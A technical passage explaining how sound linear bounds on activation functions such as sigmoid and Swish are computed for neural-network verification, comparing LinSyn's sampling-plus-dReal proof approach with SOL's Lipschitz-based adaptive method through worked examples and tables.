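If f is concave on the whole interval, its upper hull is f itself. The best upper line is then the tangent at the centre,

f(x_c) + f′(x_c)·(x − x_c).

For a concave function f, the best lower line is the chord between the endpoints, because f is never below its chord and no sound lower line can be above f at either end. For a convex function the roles are reversed, so the chord is the best upper line and the tangent at the centre is the best lower line.

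The lines for Swish on [−2, 2] in the two-neuron network come from this method, so they enclose the smallest area of any pair of sound lines, up to rounding.

*OVERT* (2021), which presents a method for verifying networks that control physical systems, had already proved that the midpoint tangent is the best of all tangents to a strictly concave function. Biktairov and Deshmukh's later theorem compares it with every sound line, not only tangents. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies both recipes to tanh on intervals to the left of zero, where tanh is convex. The lower line is the tangent at the midpoint m, with slope 1 − tanh²(m), and the upper line is the chord.

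The theorem also holds for functions of several inputs, with the centre of the box in place of the midpoint. For a concave function, the upper bound is the tangent plane at the centre. For a convex function, a plane that lies on or above the function at every corner of the box does so throughout the box, so a linear program with one constraint per corner gives an exact answer. For k inputs, the box has 2ᵏ corners, which is manageable when k is small.

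The sigmoid is neither convex nor concave on [−1, 3.5]. Its upper hull runs straight from the left end of the curve until it touches the curve again near x = 0.49, then follows the curve. The centre of the interval, x = 1.25, is in the part where the hull follows the curve, so the best upper line is the tangent at that point, about 0.1731x + 0.5609. Its height at the centre is 0.7773.

The fitted line reaches only 0.7665 at the centre. It can be lower there than every sound line because it must satisfy only four constraints instead of infinitely many. Its height is useful when the best sound line is unknown, because no sound line can be lower at the centre. Once the shift is known, the user can tell how far the finished bound could be from the best one.

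For verifiers that adjust the slope, Kern and colleagues prove that only slopes between the hull's smallest and largest slopes are worth trying. For this sigmoid, these slopes range from about 0.028 to 0.236. A sound line steeper than 0.236 can touch the hull only at the left end. Reducing its slope to 0.236 while keeping its height at that end gives a line that is still sound and lower everywhere else.

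### How many samples, and where

The linear program lowers the line as far as possible while keeping it on or above every sample. With one input, the line usually passes through two samples, one on each side of the centre. If the function is concave between them, it is above the line there, so the candidate is unsound. In the sigmoid example, the line is below the curve between x = 0.25 and x = 1.5, and the largest gap is 0.016, near x = 0.91.

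The table shows how other samples from the same interval affect the line. The last column gives the line's height at the centre after the smallest shift that makes it sound. The best possible value is 0.7773.

| Samples | Fitted line | Height at 1.25 | Largest distance below the sigmoid | Height at 1.25 after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.25, 1.5, 2.75 | 0.2043x + 0.5111 | 0.7665 | 0.0160 | 0.7825 |
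| 4, evenly spaced, with both ends | 0.1722x + 0.5363 | 0.7516 | 0.0257 | 0.7773 |
| 5, evenly spaced, with both ends | any slope from 0.1223 to 0.2187 | 0.7773 | 0 to 0.0136 | 0.7773 to 0.7909 |
| 10, evenly spaced, with both ends | 0.1730x + 0.5580 | 0.7743 | 0.0030 | 0.7773 |

The second candidate is further below the curve than the first, but it ends up better. The shift replaces the constant d, so only the slope is kept from the fit. In the second row, the two supporting samples, 0.5 and 2, are equally far from the centre, and the slope between them is very close to the slope of the tangent at the centre. In the first row, the supporting samples are to one side, where the sigmoid is steeper on average.

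Going from four samples to five can make the result worse. One of the five falls exactly on the centre, and all lines through it that clear its two neighbours have the same height there, so they are equally good solutions to the linear program. Solvers often return a line whose slope is at one end of the possible range, and those slopes are the worst after shifting. An even number of samples avoids this when the function is smooth and concave near the centre.

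Sampling more densely brings the candidate closer to soundness. If both ends of the interval are sampled, the fitted line can fall below the function by at most M·h²/8, where h is the spacing and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, so halving the spacing cuts this maximum to a quarter. But only the samples that support the line affect it. Removing those at −1 and 2.75 from the original four would not change the line, and neither would adding more near −1. SOL therefore adds samples mainly where the line comes close to the function.

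Leaving out an end of the interval is riskier. The samples in LinSyn's example stop at 2.75, which is 0.75 short of the right end. This does no harm to the sigmoid's upper line, but the same gap would make a convex function's upper line too low at that end. For example, Swish is convex on [−2, 2]. If it is sampled at −2, −1, 0 and 1, the fitted upper line passes through the samples at −2 and 1 and is 0.71 below Swish at x = 2. Adding a sample at 2 makes the fitted line the chord, which is the correct upper line.

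Random samples have this problem too. Balunović and colleagues give the example of a pixel sampled at rotations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians from the range 0 to π/4. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44 across these samples, and the fitted lower line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. At π/4, about 0.785, the line is at 0.36, above the pixel's value of about 0.30. Their program also minimises a slightly different quantity, the average gap over the samples. This is equivalent to optimising the line's height at the average sample position, here 0.38, instead of at the centre, 0.393. The two positions coincide when the samples are evenly spaced and include both ends.

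For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the interval on which decomposition did badly, eight evenly spaced samples are enough. The fitted lower line is 1.063x − 0.368, and it rises above Swish by less than 0.002. Its height at the centre is 1.758, compared with 1.756 for the best sound line. One sample happens to be at 1.5, close to the point near 1.66 where the best line touches Swish, and another is at 5.5, where that line meets Swish again.

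Experiments on images also suggest that small samples suffice. For rotations combined with scaling, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5% of images in 1.2 seconds with 100 samples per pixel. Using 10,000 samples and a much finer tolerance when correcting the line raised this only to 98.2% and took 46 seconds. With 100 samples and a coarser tolerance, the figure was 54.8%, so precision in the correction mattered far more than the number of samples. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, found no major improvement beyond 10 samples, even on fairly wide intervals of 6 degrees. They also found that fitting the line improved precision significantly, even though the correction can make any line sound.

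*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng et al., 2024) replaces the single line with several connected linear pieces, which can follow a curve more closely. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the scheme to changes of perspective, which distort an image more than rotations do.

### Solving the program quickly

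LinSyn solves two linear programs for each neuron with the commercial solver Gurobi. SOL may solve dozens for a single line, because it refits the line each time it adds samples.

With only one input, a general solver is unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that an optimal line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer to all of them. For each sample, they consider the lines through it that stay on the correct side of the other samples and calculate the best slope directly, then keep the best line overall. A graphics card can do this for every pixel at once. Their whole method ran up to 526 times faster than the original, but that figure includes other changes and compares a graphics card with an ordinary processor.

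Biktairov and Deshmukh use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible heights at the centre. To test a guess h, the procedure looks at all lines through the point (x_c, h). Each sample (xᵢ, yᵢ) to the right of the centre sets a minimum slope, and each sample to the left sets a maximum:

slope ≥ (yᵢ − h)/(xᵢ − x_c) for samples on the right

slope ≤ (h − yᵢ)/(x_c − xᵢ) for samples on the left

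If the largest minimum is no greater than the smallest maximum, some line of height h lies on or above every sample, and the search continues with lower heights. Otherwise, h is too low.

In the sigmoid example, the search for the height starts between 0.2689 and 0.9399, the smallest and largest sampled values. The first guess, 0.6044, is too low because the sample at 1.5 requires a slope of at least 0.853, while the one at 0.25 allows at most 0.042. The next guess, 0.7722, allows any slope from 0.182 to 0.210, so the answer is at most 0.7722. After 17 halvings, the height is known to within 0.00001.

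The paper's pseudocode mistakenly takes the largest of the left-hand limits where it needs the smallest. Implemented as printed, it would produce a line that passes 0.019 below the sample at 0.25 in the sigmoid example.

When several slopes are possible, the procedure picks the middle of the range. For the five samples in the table, the middle slope is 0.1705, which is close to the best line's slope of 0.1731, so the shifted line would be almost optimal.

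To choose a solver for SOL, Biktairov and Deshmukh generated 2,000 problems for each of GELU, Log Log and Swish. Each problem had 500 random sample points in an interval with random endpoints between −2 and 2. They compared bisection with three other solvers: Gurobi, SciPy's linear-programming routine, and their own implementation of an algorithm by Nimrod Megiddo. Bisection was clearly the fastest at every accuracy they tested, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸.

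The running times of the two general solvers barely changed with the requested accuracy. Biktairov and Deshmukh suggest this may be because their elaborate routines take time to set up. Problems with two unknowns are so small that setup can take longer than the actual solving. Megiddo's algorithm finds the exact answer in time proportional to the number of samples, so in theory it should be the fastest when the required accuracy is high enough, but in practice it did too much work per sample. Bisection makes more passes over the samples as the accuracy increases, but each pass consists of little more than 500 divisions and comparisons.

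The random points don't match the samples that SOL actually produces, which cluster near the places where the line touches the function. Biktairov and Deshmukh considered the differences in speed large enough to ignore this mismatch. Bisection works only for functions of one input, because it relies on every sample being to the left or right of the centre. The products inside an LSTM have two inputs, so they still need a general linear program.

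## Proving the candidate with the solver dReal

The line fitted to the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], 0.2043x + 0.5111, runs below the curve between about x = 0.25 and x = 1.5, so a verifier can't use it yet. LinSyn's second half raises the line by an estimated amount, then tries to prove that the raised line is sound using dReal, an open-source SMT solver that accepts exponentials and sines. Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced the solver in *dReal* (2013).

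### Shifting the line

Let

v(x) = 0.2043x + 0.5111 − sigmoid(x).

Paulsen and Wang call v the violation, although it is negative where the line violates the bound. If the smallest value of v is negative, the line has to rise by at least that much.

LinSyn estimates the smallest value of v with L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimiser for functions on a bounded range. LinSyn evaluates v at evenly spaced points and starts the optimiser from the point with the lowest value. The optimiser then uses the derivative to find which direction lowers v, and stops when no small step lowers it further. Suppose the starting point is x = 1.25, where v is −0.0108. The derivative of v is 0.2043 − s(1 − s), where s = sigmoid(x). At 1.25 it equals 0.031, so v decreases to the left. The derivative reaches zero at x = 0.9138, where v = −0.015988. Paulsen and Wang computed their derivatives with Mathematica, but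 the optimiser can also estimate them from nearby values of v.

The estimate is usually within 10⁻⁸ of the true minimum, though nothing guarantees this. LinSyn therefore adds a margin of 10⁻⁶ for the optimiser's error, plus 2δ, where δ is a tolerance that dReal needs. With δ = 10⁻⁷, the value in the LinSyn experiments, the total shift is 0.015989 and the new line is

0.2043x + 0.52708899.

LinSyn then uses dReal to try to prove that this line is sound. If the proof fails, LinSyn raises the line by another 10⁻⁶ and tries again until a proof succeeds. For a lower line, the procedure is the same, except that LinSyn shifts the line down.

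The new line is sound but not the tightest, because the shift keeps the fitted slope. Apart from the margin, it is the tangent at x = 0.9138, while the tightest line is the tangent at x = 1.25. Its height at the centre is 0.7825 instead of 0.7773, so the area between line and curve is about 8% larger than necessary. The margin accounts for almost none of this excess.

The optimiser has already found the point where the candidate is worst, so the user can add that point to the samples and fit again. This takes little computation and recovers most of the loss. With a fifth sample at 0.914, the slope becomes 0.1771, and after a new shift the height at the centre is 0.7774. SOL refits in a similar way, but LinSyn fits only once.

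A solver could also search for the slope and the height together, but this is slow, so LinSyn avoids it. The solver would have to decide whether there are coefficients c and d such that the bound holds for all x. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends dReal's approach to questions of this form, combining it with numerical optimisation and a loop that uses counterexamples to correct each guess.

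### The question and its two answers

Write g(x) for the gap between the raised line and the curve:

g(x) = 0.2043x + 0.52708899 − sigmoid(x).

LinSyn asks dReal for a counterexample: is there an x in [−1, 3.5] with g(x) < 0? In dReal's Python interface this takes a few lines:

```
from dreal import *
x = Variable("x")
f = And(-1 <= x, x <= 3.5,
        0.2043*x + 0.52708899 < 1/(1 + exp(-x)))
print(CheckSatisfiability(f, 0.0000001))
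```

The last number is δ. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines the two answers dReal can give. "Unsat" means the formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means a slightly loosened version of the formula, its δ-weakening, has one. For example, the δ-weakening of x = 0 is |x| ≤ δ. For the sigmoid, the δ-weakening replaces the condition g(x) < 0 with g(x) < δ.

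Every solution of the original formula also solves the loosened one, but not the other way round, so the two answers overlap. Which answer dReal may give depends on the smallest gap between the line and the curve:

| Smallest gap | Is the line sound? | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| negative | no | δ-sat |
| between 0 and δ | yes | either |
| more than δ | yes | unsat |

An "unsat" answer therefore proves the bound exactly. dReal's website illustrates this with an inequality from the Flyspeck project, which formally proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres. dReal returned "unsat" for it in under a second at a δ of 0.001, and the result is exact despite the coarse δ.

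"δ-sat" leaves the bound undecided, because it establishes only that the line comes within δ of the curve somewhere or crosses it. dReal also returns a small box of input values. In the documentation's example, which asks for x, y and z with sin(x) + cos(y) = z, the interval for x runs from 1.24723 to 1.24758. The box may not contain a true solution, but the user can look for a counterexample by evaluating the gap at a point inside. For the unshifted line, the gap at a point near 0.914 is −0.016, so that point is a counterexample. If the gap is positive and smaller than δ, the line may still be sound.

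The table also shows why LinSyn's margin includes 2δ. A line that exactly touches the curve is sound, but dReal may answer "δ-sat" for it indefinitely. The raised sigmoid line clears the curve by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or twelve times δ, so dReal must answer "unsat". If the optimiser has found the right minimum, the loop should end after one call.

### Why dReal needs the tolerance

As Gao, Avigad and Clarke note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), no algorithm can decide whether every formula over the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and sine is true. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, such a formula can state that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can correctly decide this for every equation.

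This argument does not quite apply to activation functions, because it needs variables with an unlimited range and a verifier always works on a bounded interval. Gao and colleagues leave open the bounded case with sine, though they expect it to be undecidable too. They prove that bounding the variables does not make the problem decidable if formulas may contain any computable function. For any program, they define a number that is zero if the program runs forever and positive if it stops, so an exact test for zero would solve the halting problem. For formulas with exponentials but no sines, which cover sigmoid, tanh and Swish, nobody knows whether an exact procedure exists.

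In practice, the solver needs a tolerance so that it can stop when a line touches the curve exactly, where the smallest gap is zero. Even if a numerical method computes this gap to 1,000 digits, its result will always be a range that includes values on both sides of zero, so it can never rule out a tiny crossing.

Gao and colleagues prove that with bounded variables and a positive δ, an answer always exists and an algorithm can find it. Their proof uses a grid. For the sigmoid line it goes as follows:

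1. Make the grid so fine that g changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute g at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the loosened formula has a solution. Answer "δ-sat".
4. Otherwise g is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and hence at least δ/8 everywhere. Answer "unsat".

At δ = 10⁻⁷ this procedure needs about 16 million evaluations for a single line, because the slope of g reaches 0.176 near the right end of the interval. It works in principle but would be far too slow for a verifier, which needs two lines for each of several thousand neurons.

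### Pruning and splitting

dReal avoids the grid by discarding whole regions at a time. If interval arithmetic gives a range for g that lies wholly above zero on some region, the region contains no counterexample, and dReal can discard it. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and tries again.

For the sigmoid the calculation is easy because the line and the curve both rise. The smallest value that interval arithmetic allows on [p, q] is the line's height at p minus the curve's height at q. Here are some steps for the right half of the interval:

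| Region | Lowest value of g that interval arithmetic allows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3.5] | −0.648 | cut at 1.25 |
| [1.25, 3.5] | −0.188 | cut at 2.375 |
| [2.375, 3.5] | 0.042 | discard |
| [1.25, 2.375] | −0.132 | cut at 1.8125 |
| [1.8125, 2.375] | −0.018 | cut at 2.09375 |
| [1.8125, 2.09375] | 0.007 | discard |
| [2.09375, 2.375] | 0.040 | discard |

Seven evaluations rule out counterexamples to the right of 1.8125. The negative values appear because x occurs in both the line and the sigmoid, which is the dependency problem again. They don't mean that the line crosses the curve.

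A region contains no solution to the loosened formula if a lower bound on the gap exceeds δ. Paulsen and Wang describe this test incorrectly. They say that dReal computes an upper bound on the gap and concludes that a region has no solution if this bound is less than δ. But if the gap is always less than δ, every point in the region is a solution. On [0.9, 0.92], for example, the gap of the original, unshifted line lies between −0.0201 and −0.0119, so every point is a counterexample, yet the test as described would discard the region. The mistake affects only the explanation, since dReal carries out the test itself.

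dReal can also shrink a region without cutting it. Gao and colleagues illustrate this pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, where x is in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were between 2 and 4, the left side would be between −15 and −2, so y must be in [0, 2]. The same reasoning works on the sigmoid line. On [1.25, 3.5] the sigmoid never exceeds 0.9707, so a counterexample there must satisfy 0.2043x + 0.5271 < 0.9707, which gives x < 2.172. The sigmoid at 2.172 is only 0.8977, so x must be below 1.814, and repeating the step lowers the limit to 1.629. After ten rounds the upper limit is 1.229, which is less than 1.25, so dReal has eliminated the whole region without cutting it.

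According to Gao and colleagues, a pruning rule must meet three conditions for the solver's answers to be correct. It must never enlarge a region. It must keep every true solution, since otherwise "unsat" could be false. If any of the region remains, interval arithmetic on that part must still allow a solution. Their example for the last condition is x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1]. A rule that reduced this interval to the single point 1 would make the solver answer "δ-sat", although x² + 1 equals 2 there.

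For formulas with several cases, such as those for ReLU or hard tanh, dReal also uses a Boolean solver, which picks combinations of cases for the interval method to check.

### The point of contact and the price of a smaller δ

Most of the computation takes place near x = 0.9138, where the line almost touches the curve. On a region of width w, interval arithmetic compares the line's height at the left end with the curve's height at the right end. The test therefore succeeds only if the gap at the left end is larger than the curve's rise across the region, which is about 0.2043w near this point. At the point of contact the gap is 0.0000012, so the region must be narrower than about 0.000006. At a distance of 0.1 the gap has grown to about 0.0004, and a width of 0.002 is narrow enough.

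Covering the whole interval takes about 2,800 regions if each is as wide as permitted. Repeated halving needs more, because it rarely produces regions of exactly that width. Pruning without cuts also makes slow progress, because each round moves the end of the region by only the gap divided by 0.2043.

dReal stops cutting when a region is narrower than a limit ε, and then it returns this region with the answer "δ-sat". Gao and colleagues choose ε so small that the functions in the formula change by less than δ across a region of that width. For the sigmoid line, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would do, which takes about 25 halvings of the original interval. The raised line needs only about 20 halvings at the point of contact, so dReal finishes its proof before it reaches the limit. Without the margin, no region containing the point of contact would ever pass the test, and dReal would cut down to the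 limit and answer "δ-sat".

A smaller δ allows a smaller margin, which requires narrower regions. The number of regions grows with one over the square root of the margin, so a hundredth of the margin means ten times as many. For the sigmoid line, with LinSyn's margin of 10⁻⁶ + 2δ, the figures are approximately:

| δ | Margin | Regions | Height at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.002001 | 70 | 0.7845 |
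| 10⁻⁵ | 0.000021 | 670 | 0.7825 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000012 | 2,800 | 0.7825 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000001002 | 3,100 | 0.7825 |

Reducing δ below 10⁻⁷ achieves nothing because the constant 10⁻⁶ dominates. Increasing it to 10⁻⁵ would cut the work to a quarter and raise the line by only 0.00002, compared with the 0.005 lost to the wrong slope. Paulsen and Wang chose 10⁻⁷ because it gave tight bounds in acceptable time, and they suspect that a larger δ would be faster. On this example, 10⁻⁵ looks like the better choice.

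These counts assume plain interval arithmetic. A pruning rule that also bounds the slope of g could clear a region 0.007 wide at the point of contact, because g is almost flat there. dReal has a command-line option that adds one more pruning rule, called a polytope contractor. The number of regions in practice depends on which rules are used.

### Why Z3 can't do this job

Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, is far better known than dReal and gives answers without a δ, but its exact method for nonlinear formulas covers only polynomials. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* describes this part of Z3 as a self-contained solver for "Tarski's fragment of polynomial arithmetic", which consists of formulas built from addition, multiplication and comparisons of real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that an exact procedure exists for these formulas. The sigmoid falls outside this fragment because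 it contains e^(−x), which no polynomial equals.

According to the reply to Nguyen's question *z3 support for nonlinear arithmetic*, Z3 does not support functions such as sine and cosine, or 2^x with a variable exponent. The answer is old, but later improvements have also concerned polynomials. Version 4.13.1 added a faster technique for polynomial formulas, according to Z3's *Release Notes*. Even these formulas take a lot of computation, and Microsoft's guide to Z3 calls nonlinear real arithmetic "very expensive".

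De Moura and Passmore's *Computation in Real Closed Infinitesimal and Transcendental Extensions of the Rationals* presents a library that computes exactly with constants such as π and e. A bound on the sigmoid, however, involves e^(−x) for every x in an interval, which no finite list of constants can cover.

Z3 would work well for ReLU, PReLU and hard tanh, which consist of straight pieces, and the user would need neither δ nor a margin. Z3 is restricted to polynomials, but the solver cvc5 also accepts exponentials, sines and several related functions, as its *Theory Reference* shows. However, cvc5 isn't guaranteed to answer every question about these functions, because formulas with sines are undecidable. Paulsen and Wang chose dReal because it was the only framework they knew of that always reaches a decision for any computable function.

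### When the loop struggles

The optimiser can settle in the wrong minimum. Paulsen and Wang consider this unlikely because activation functions have few dips, but it can happen with Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. The lower line fitted to eight samples passes through the samples at 1.5 and 5.5, so the violation is zero at both. Between the samples, near 1.66, the line is too high by 0.0016. If LinSyn picks its starting point from the same eight samples, the two zeros tie for the lowest value. From 1.5, the optimiser moves to 1.66 and finds the true minimum. From 5.5, it can't move because the violation increases to the left and the interval ends on the right. It then returns zero, so the line isn't shifted.

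The final bound would still be sound, because LinSyn returns a bound only after dReal proves it. But LinSyn would have to lower the line by 0.0016 in steps of 0.000001, calling dReal at each step, for about 1,600 calls instead of one. The symptom is a long series of "δ-sat" answers whose boxes are far from the optimiser's minimum. Restarting the optimiser from one of those boxes would end the series almost immediately. LinSyn's published algorithm doesn't do this, and it sets no limit on the number of calls.

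A mismatch in δ can also cause a long series of calls. If the user forgets to pass δ to dReal's command-line program, the program uses its default of 0.001, which is ten thousand times LinSyn's value. The sigmoid line, which is 0.0000012 above the curve, is then in the range where dReal may give either answer, and LinSyn might have to raise the line about a thousand times before "unsat" was the only permitted answer. In this case the boxes stay close to the optimiser's minimum, and the gap inside them is positive. Setting δ explicitly and using the same value in the margin fixes the problem.

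If dReal doesn't support an operation, the user can't write a formula that contains it. Paulsen and Wang didn't encounter this problem with any activation function, though they used the tanh version of GELU rather than the erf version. *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, by Bae, Kong and Gao, lists polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and solutions of differential equations among the functions that dReal handles. To add another, a programmer has to supply an interval extension, a rule that takes an interval and returns one containing every possible result. This is simple for erf because the function always increases, so the rule evaluates it at both ends and rounds outwards.

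Extra inputs slow dReal down. With two inputs, it has to cover an area around the point of contact instead of a short stretch of line. If both directions had the sigmoid's slope and curvature, plain interval arithmetic would need about ten million regions instead of 2,800. LinSyn did handle the two-input products in LSTMs, so dReal evidently prunes much better than that, but Paulsen and Wang tested nothing with more than two inputs. The problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines, and known methods can take exponentially longer as the number of variables grows. Some large formulas are easier, though. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) report in *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* that dReal solved benchmarks with several hundred variables and differential equations. How tightly the variables constrain one another matters as much as how many there are, and the inputs of an activation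 function don't constrain one another, since each can take any value in its interval.

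## Proving a bound from limits on how fast the function changes

LinSyn needs the solver dReal because a line fitted to samples can cross the function between them. SOL, by Biktairov and Deshmukh, rules out such crossings without a solver. If the function can't change faster than a known rate, a line that is far enough above it at one point must also stay above it nearby. SOL uses this fact to prove its lines sound and to limit how far they can be from the best possible ones.

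### From one point to a whole cell

SOL divides the interval into cells and evaluates the function f at the centre of each. Take a cell with centre m and half-width δ, an upper line g with slope a, and a Lipschitz constant L₁ for f. Between m and any other x in the cell, the line changes by at most |a|δ and the function by at most L₁δ. In the worst case the line falls while the function rises, so

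g(x) − f(x) ≥ g(m) − f(m) − (|a| + L₁)δ.

The slope of a line fitted to samples never exceeds L₁ in absolute value. The line usually passes through two samples, so its slope is the function's average rate of change between them. The line is therefore sound on the whole cell if the gap at the centre is at least 2L₁δ (the rate threshold).

Other researchers use almost the same inequality. *POLAR* (2021), a method for neural networks that control physical systems, approximates activation functions by polynomials and bounds the error on each segment by the error at its centre plus L₁ times the segment's width. *Optimization techniques for modeling with piecewise-linear functions* (2025) keeps separate constants for the function and its approximation.

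For the sigmoid, L₁ is 0.25, which gives a rate threshold of δ/2. Where the line touches a sample, the gap is zero, so SOL has to raise the line by the full threshold. Keeping this shift to 0.001 requires δ to be at most 0.002, so the interval [−1, 3.5] needs 1,125 equal cells. Reducing the shift to 0.0001 would take 11,250 cells.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) also bounds approximation errors by sampling, but it uses the fact that the sigmoid's slope always lies between 0 and 0.25. The gap between the sigmoid and a line of slope 0.1731 therefore changes at a rate of at most 0.1731, instead of the 0.5 used in the rate threshold. This reduces the number of cells needed to 390, but the number still grows in proportion to the accuracy required.

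### The threshold that matters near a point of contact

The rate threshold is calculated as if the line and the function move apart at the fastest possible rate. Near a point where they touch, the two are almost parallel, and a limit on how fast the function's slope changes can account for this.

Let L₂ be a Lipschitz constant for the derivative f′. At a distance t from m, the slope of f differs from f′(m) by at most L₂t. Adding up these differences from 0 to δ shows that f stays within L₂δ²/2 of its tangent at m. The gap between the tangent and the line changes by at most |f′(m) − a|δ. The line is therefore sound on the cell if the gap at the centre is at least

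|f′(m) − a|δ + L₂δ²/2.

This is the curvature threshold. SOL computes both thresholds for every cell and uses the smaller one.

If the line touches a smooth function inside the interval, their slopes are equal there, and only L₂δ²/2 remains. For the sigmoid, L₂ is about 0.0962, so a shift of 0.001 allows a half-width of about 0.14. This is seventy times the 0.002 that the rate threshold allows.

Cells can be even wider farther from the point of contact. At a distance t from that point, the gap is roughly proportional to t² and the difference in slope to t. If the function curves there about as strongly as L₂ permits, a cell centred at t can have a half-width of 0.41t. Each successive cell then reaches 2.4 times as far from the point of contact as the previous one, so a few cells cover the interval. The number of cells grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. With the rate threshold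 alone, the sigmoid would need about a hundred cells even with the best choice of widths, and the number would grow with one over the square root of the shift, as it did for dReal with plain interval arithmetic.

### The adaptive algorithm

SOL starts with a few large cells and splits them where necessary, because where the line will touch the function isn't known in advance. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the area between the line and the function may exceed that of the best line by at most ε. Dividing ε by the interval's width gives the distance the line may be shifted.

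1. Divide the interval into a few equal cells and evaluate f at their centres.
2. Solve the discrete problem: find the line that is on or above every sample and as low as possible at the centre of the interval.
3. For each cell, compute the threshold and subtract the actual gap between line and function at the cell's centre. The result is the cell's shortfall.
4. If any shortfall exceeds the permitted shift, split those cells in half, evaluate f at the new centres, and return to step 2.
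5. Otherwise raise the line by the permitted shift and return it.

For a lower line, SOL applies the same steps to −f and negates the result. A run for the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], starting from four cells and with a permitted shift of 0.001 (so ε is 0.0045), goes like this:

| Round | Cells | Smallest half-width | Line's height at 1.25 | Largest shortfall | Cells to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
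| 1 | 4 | 0.5625 | 0.7625 | 0.0445 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2813 | 0.7735 | 0.0113 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1406 | 0.7764 | 0.0028 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0703 | 0.7771 | 0.0007 | none |

The outer two cells pass in the first round. At x = −0.4375, for example, the line is 0.079 above the sigmoid, which exceeds the curvature threshold of 0.052 but not the rate threshold of 0.281. The rate threshold alone would have required splitting all four cells. In every later round, only the two cells next to x = 1.25 fail.

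After sixteen evaluations of the sigmoid, SOL returns the line of about 0.1731x + 0.5617. The smallest cells are half the width calculated for a point of contact, because the samples that support the line are on either side of that point, where the line's slope still differs from the curve's by 0.007.

### Why the result is within the tolerance

At the centre of the interval, the best sound line is at least as high as the line fitted to samples and, because the raised line is also sound, no higher than the raised line. The fitted and raised lines differ by the permitted shift, so the raised line's excess area is at most ε. In the example, the best height must be between 0.7770 and 0.7781, and it is 0.7773. SOL's bisection for the discrete problem also has a small tolerance, which has to be added to ε.

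LinSyn gives no such guarantee, because it never refits the line. Users can calculate afterwards how large the error could be, but LinSyn has no setting that reduces it to a chosen size.

SOL is also guaranteed to terminate, because a cell can never be split again once it is so small that its rate threshold is below the permitted shift.

### Running time

That smallest cell size also determines the worst-case running time. With one input, the number of cells can grow in proportion to 1/ε. Each round takes time proportional to the number of samples and may add only one or two samples, so the total time can grow as 1/ε². For d inputs, Biktairov and Deshmukh give the worst case as ε^(−2d).

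A straight line is a bad case for SOL, because the best bound touches it everywhere, leaving no gap in any cell. This matters for activation functions that are nearly straight far from zero. On [20, 30], Swish differs from y = x by less than 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the user supplies a single value of L₂ for all inputs, 0.5, keeping the shift within 10⁻⁶ takes about 2,500 cells. A value of L₂ computed for this interval alone is below 4 × 10⁻⁸, and with it two cells are enough.

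On ordinary intervals, SOL is much faster than its worst case. Biktairov and Deshmukh generated 1,000 bounding problems for each of GELU, Log Log and Swish, with random endpoints between −3 and 3. The average time grew roughly with the square of log(1/ε), so tightening the tolerance ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ should make SOL take about four times as long.

They ran LinSyn on the same problems. They report that, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, SOL's bounds were ten times closer to optimal than LinSyn's and took a third of the time to compute. Since the exact optimum was unknown, they estimated it from SOL's most accurate results, shifted to err on the low side. They also report that SOL's bounds were tighter and faster to compute on average at every tolerance from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

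The tenfold advantage is small in absolute terms. SOL's excess area at this setting is at most about 10⁻⁵, so LinSyn's average is about 10⁻⁴ or less. The two claims are also hard to reconcile. To beat LinSyn at a tolerance of 10⁻³, SOL's average excess would have to be less than a tenth of what the tolerance allows, but in the sigmoid example it is about three quarters of that amount. The time saving is probably more useful, since the extra accuracy made almost no difference on whole networks.

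### Where the constants come from

SOL's proof of soundness depends on correct upper bounds on L₁ and L₂. Biktairov and Deshmukh assume that the user has these bounds and don't explain how to find them.

The sigmoid's constants are easy to derive by hand. With s = sigmoid(x), the first derivative is s(1 − s), which has a maximum of 0.25 at s = ½. The second derivative is s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), whose largest absolute value is 1/(6√3), about 0.09623, at x ≈ ±1.32. A program should round this up, for example to 0.0963.

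For an arbitrary function, a program can do the derivation. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) describes the usual recipe, which is to obtain a formula for the derivative by automatic differentiation and then evaluate it with interval arithmetic. For Swish, the derivative is

s + x·s·(1 − s).

On [−2, 2], s is between 0.1192 and 0.8808, and so is 1 − s. Interval arithmetic puts s(1 − s) between 0.014 and 0.776, x·s(1 − s) between −1.552 and 1.552, and the derivative between −1.433 and 2.433. So L₁ = 2.44 is a sound constant, although the true maximum is 1.091. Splitting the interval into two pieces and taking the larger result lowers the constant to 1.77, and four pieces lower it to 1.36. The same procedure on the second derivative gives L₂.

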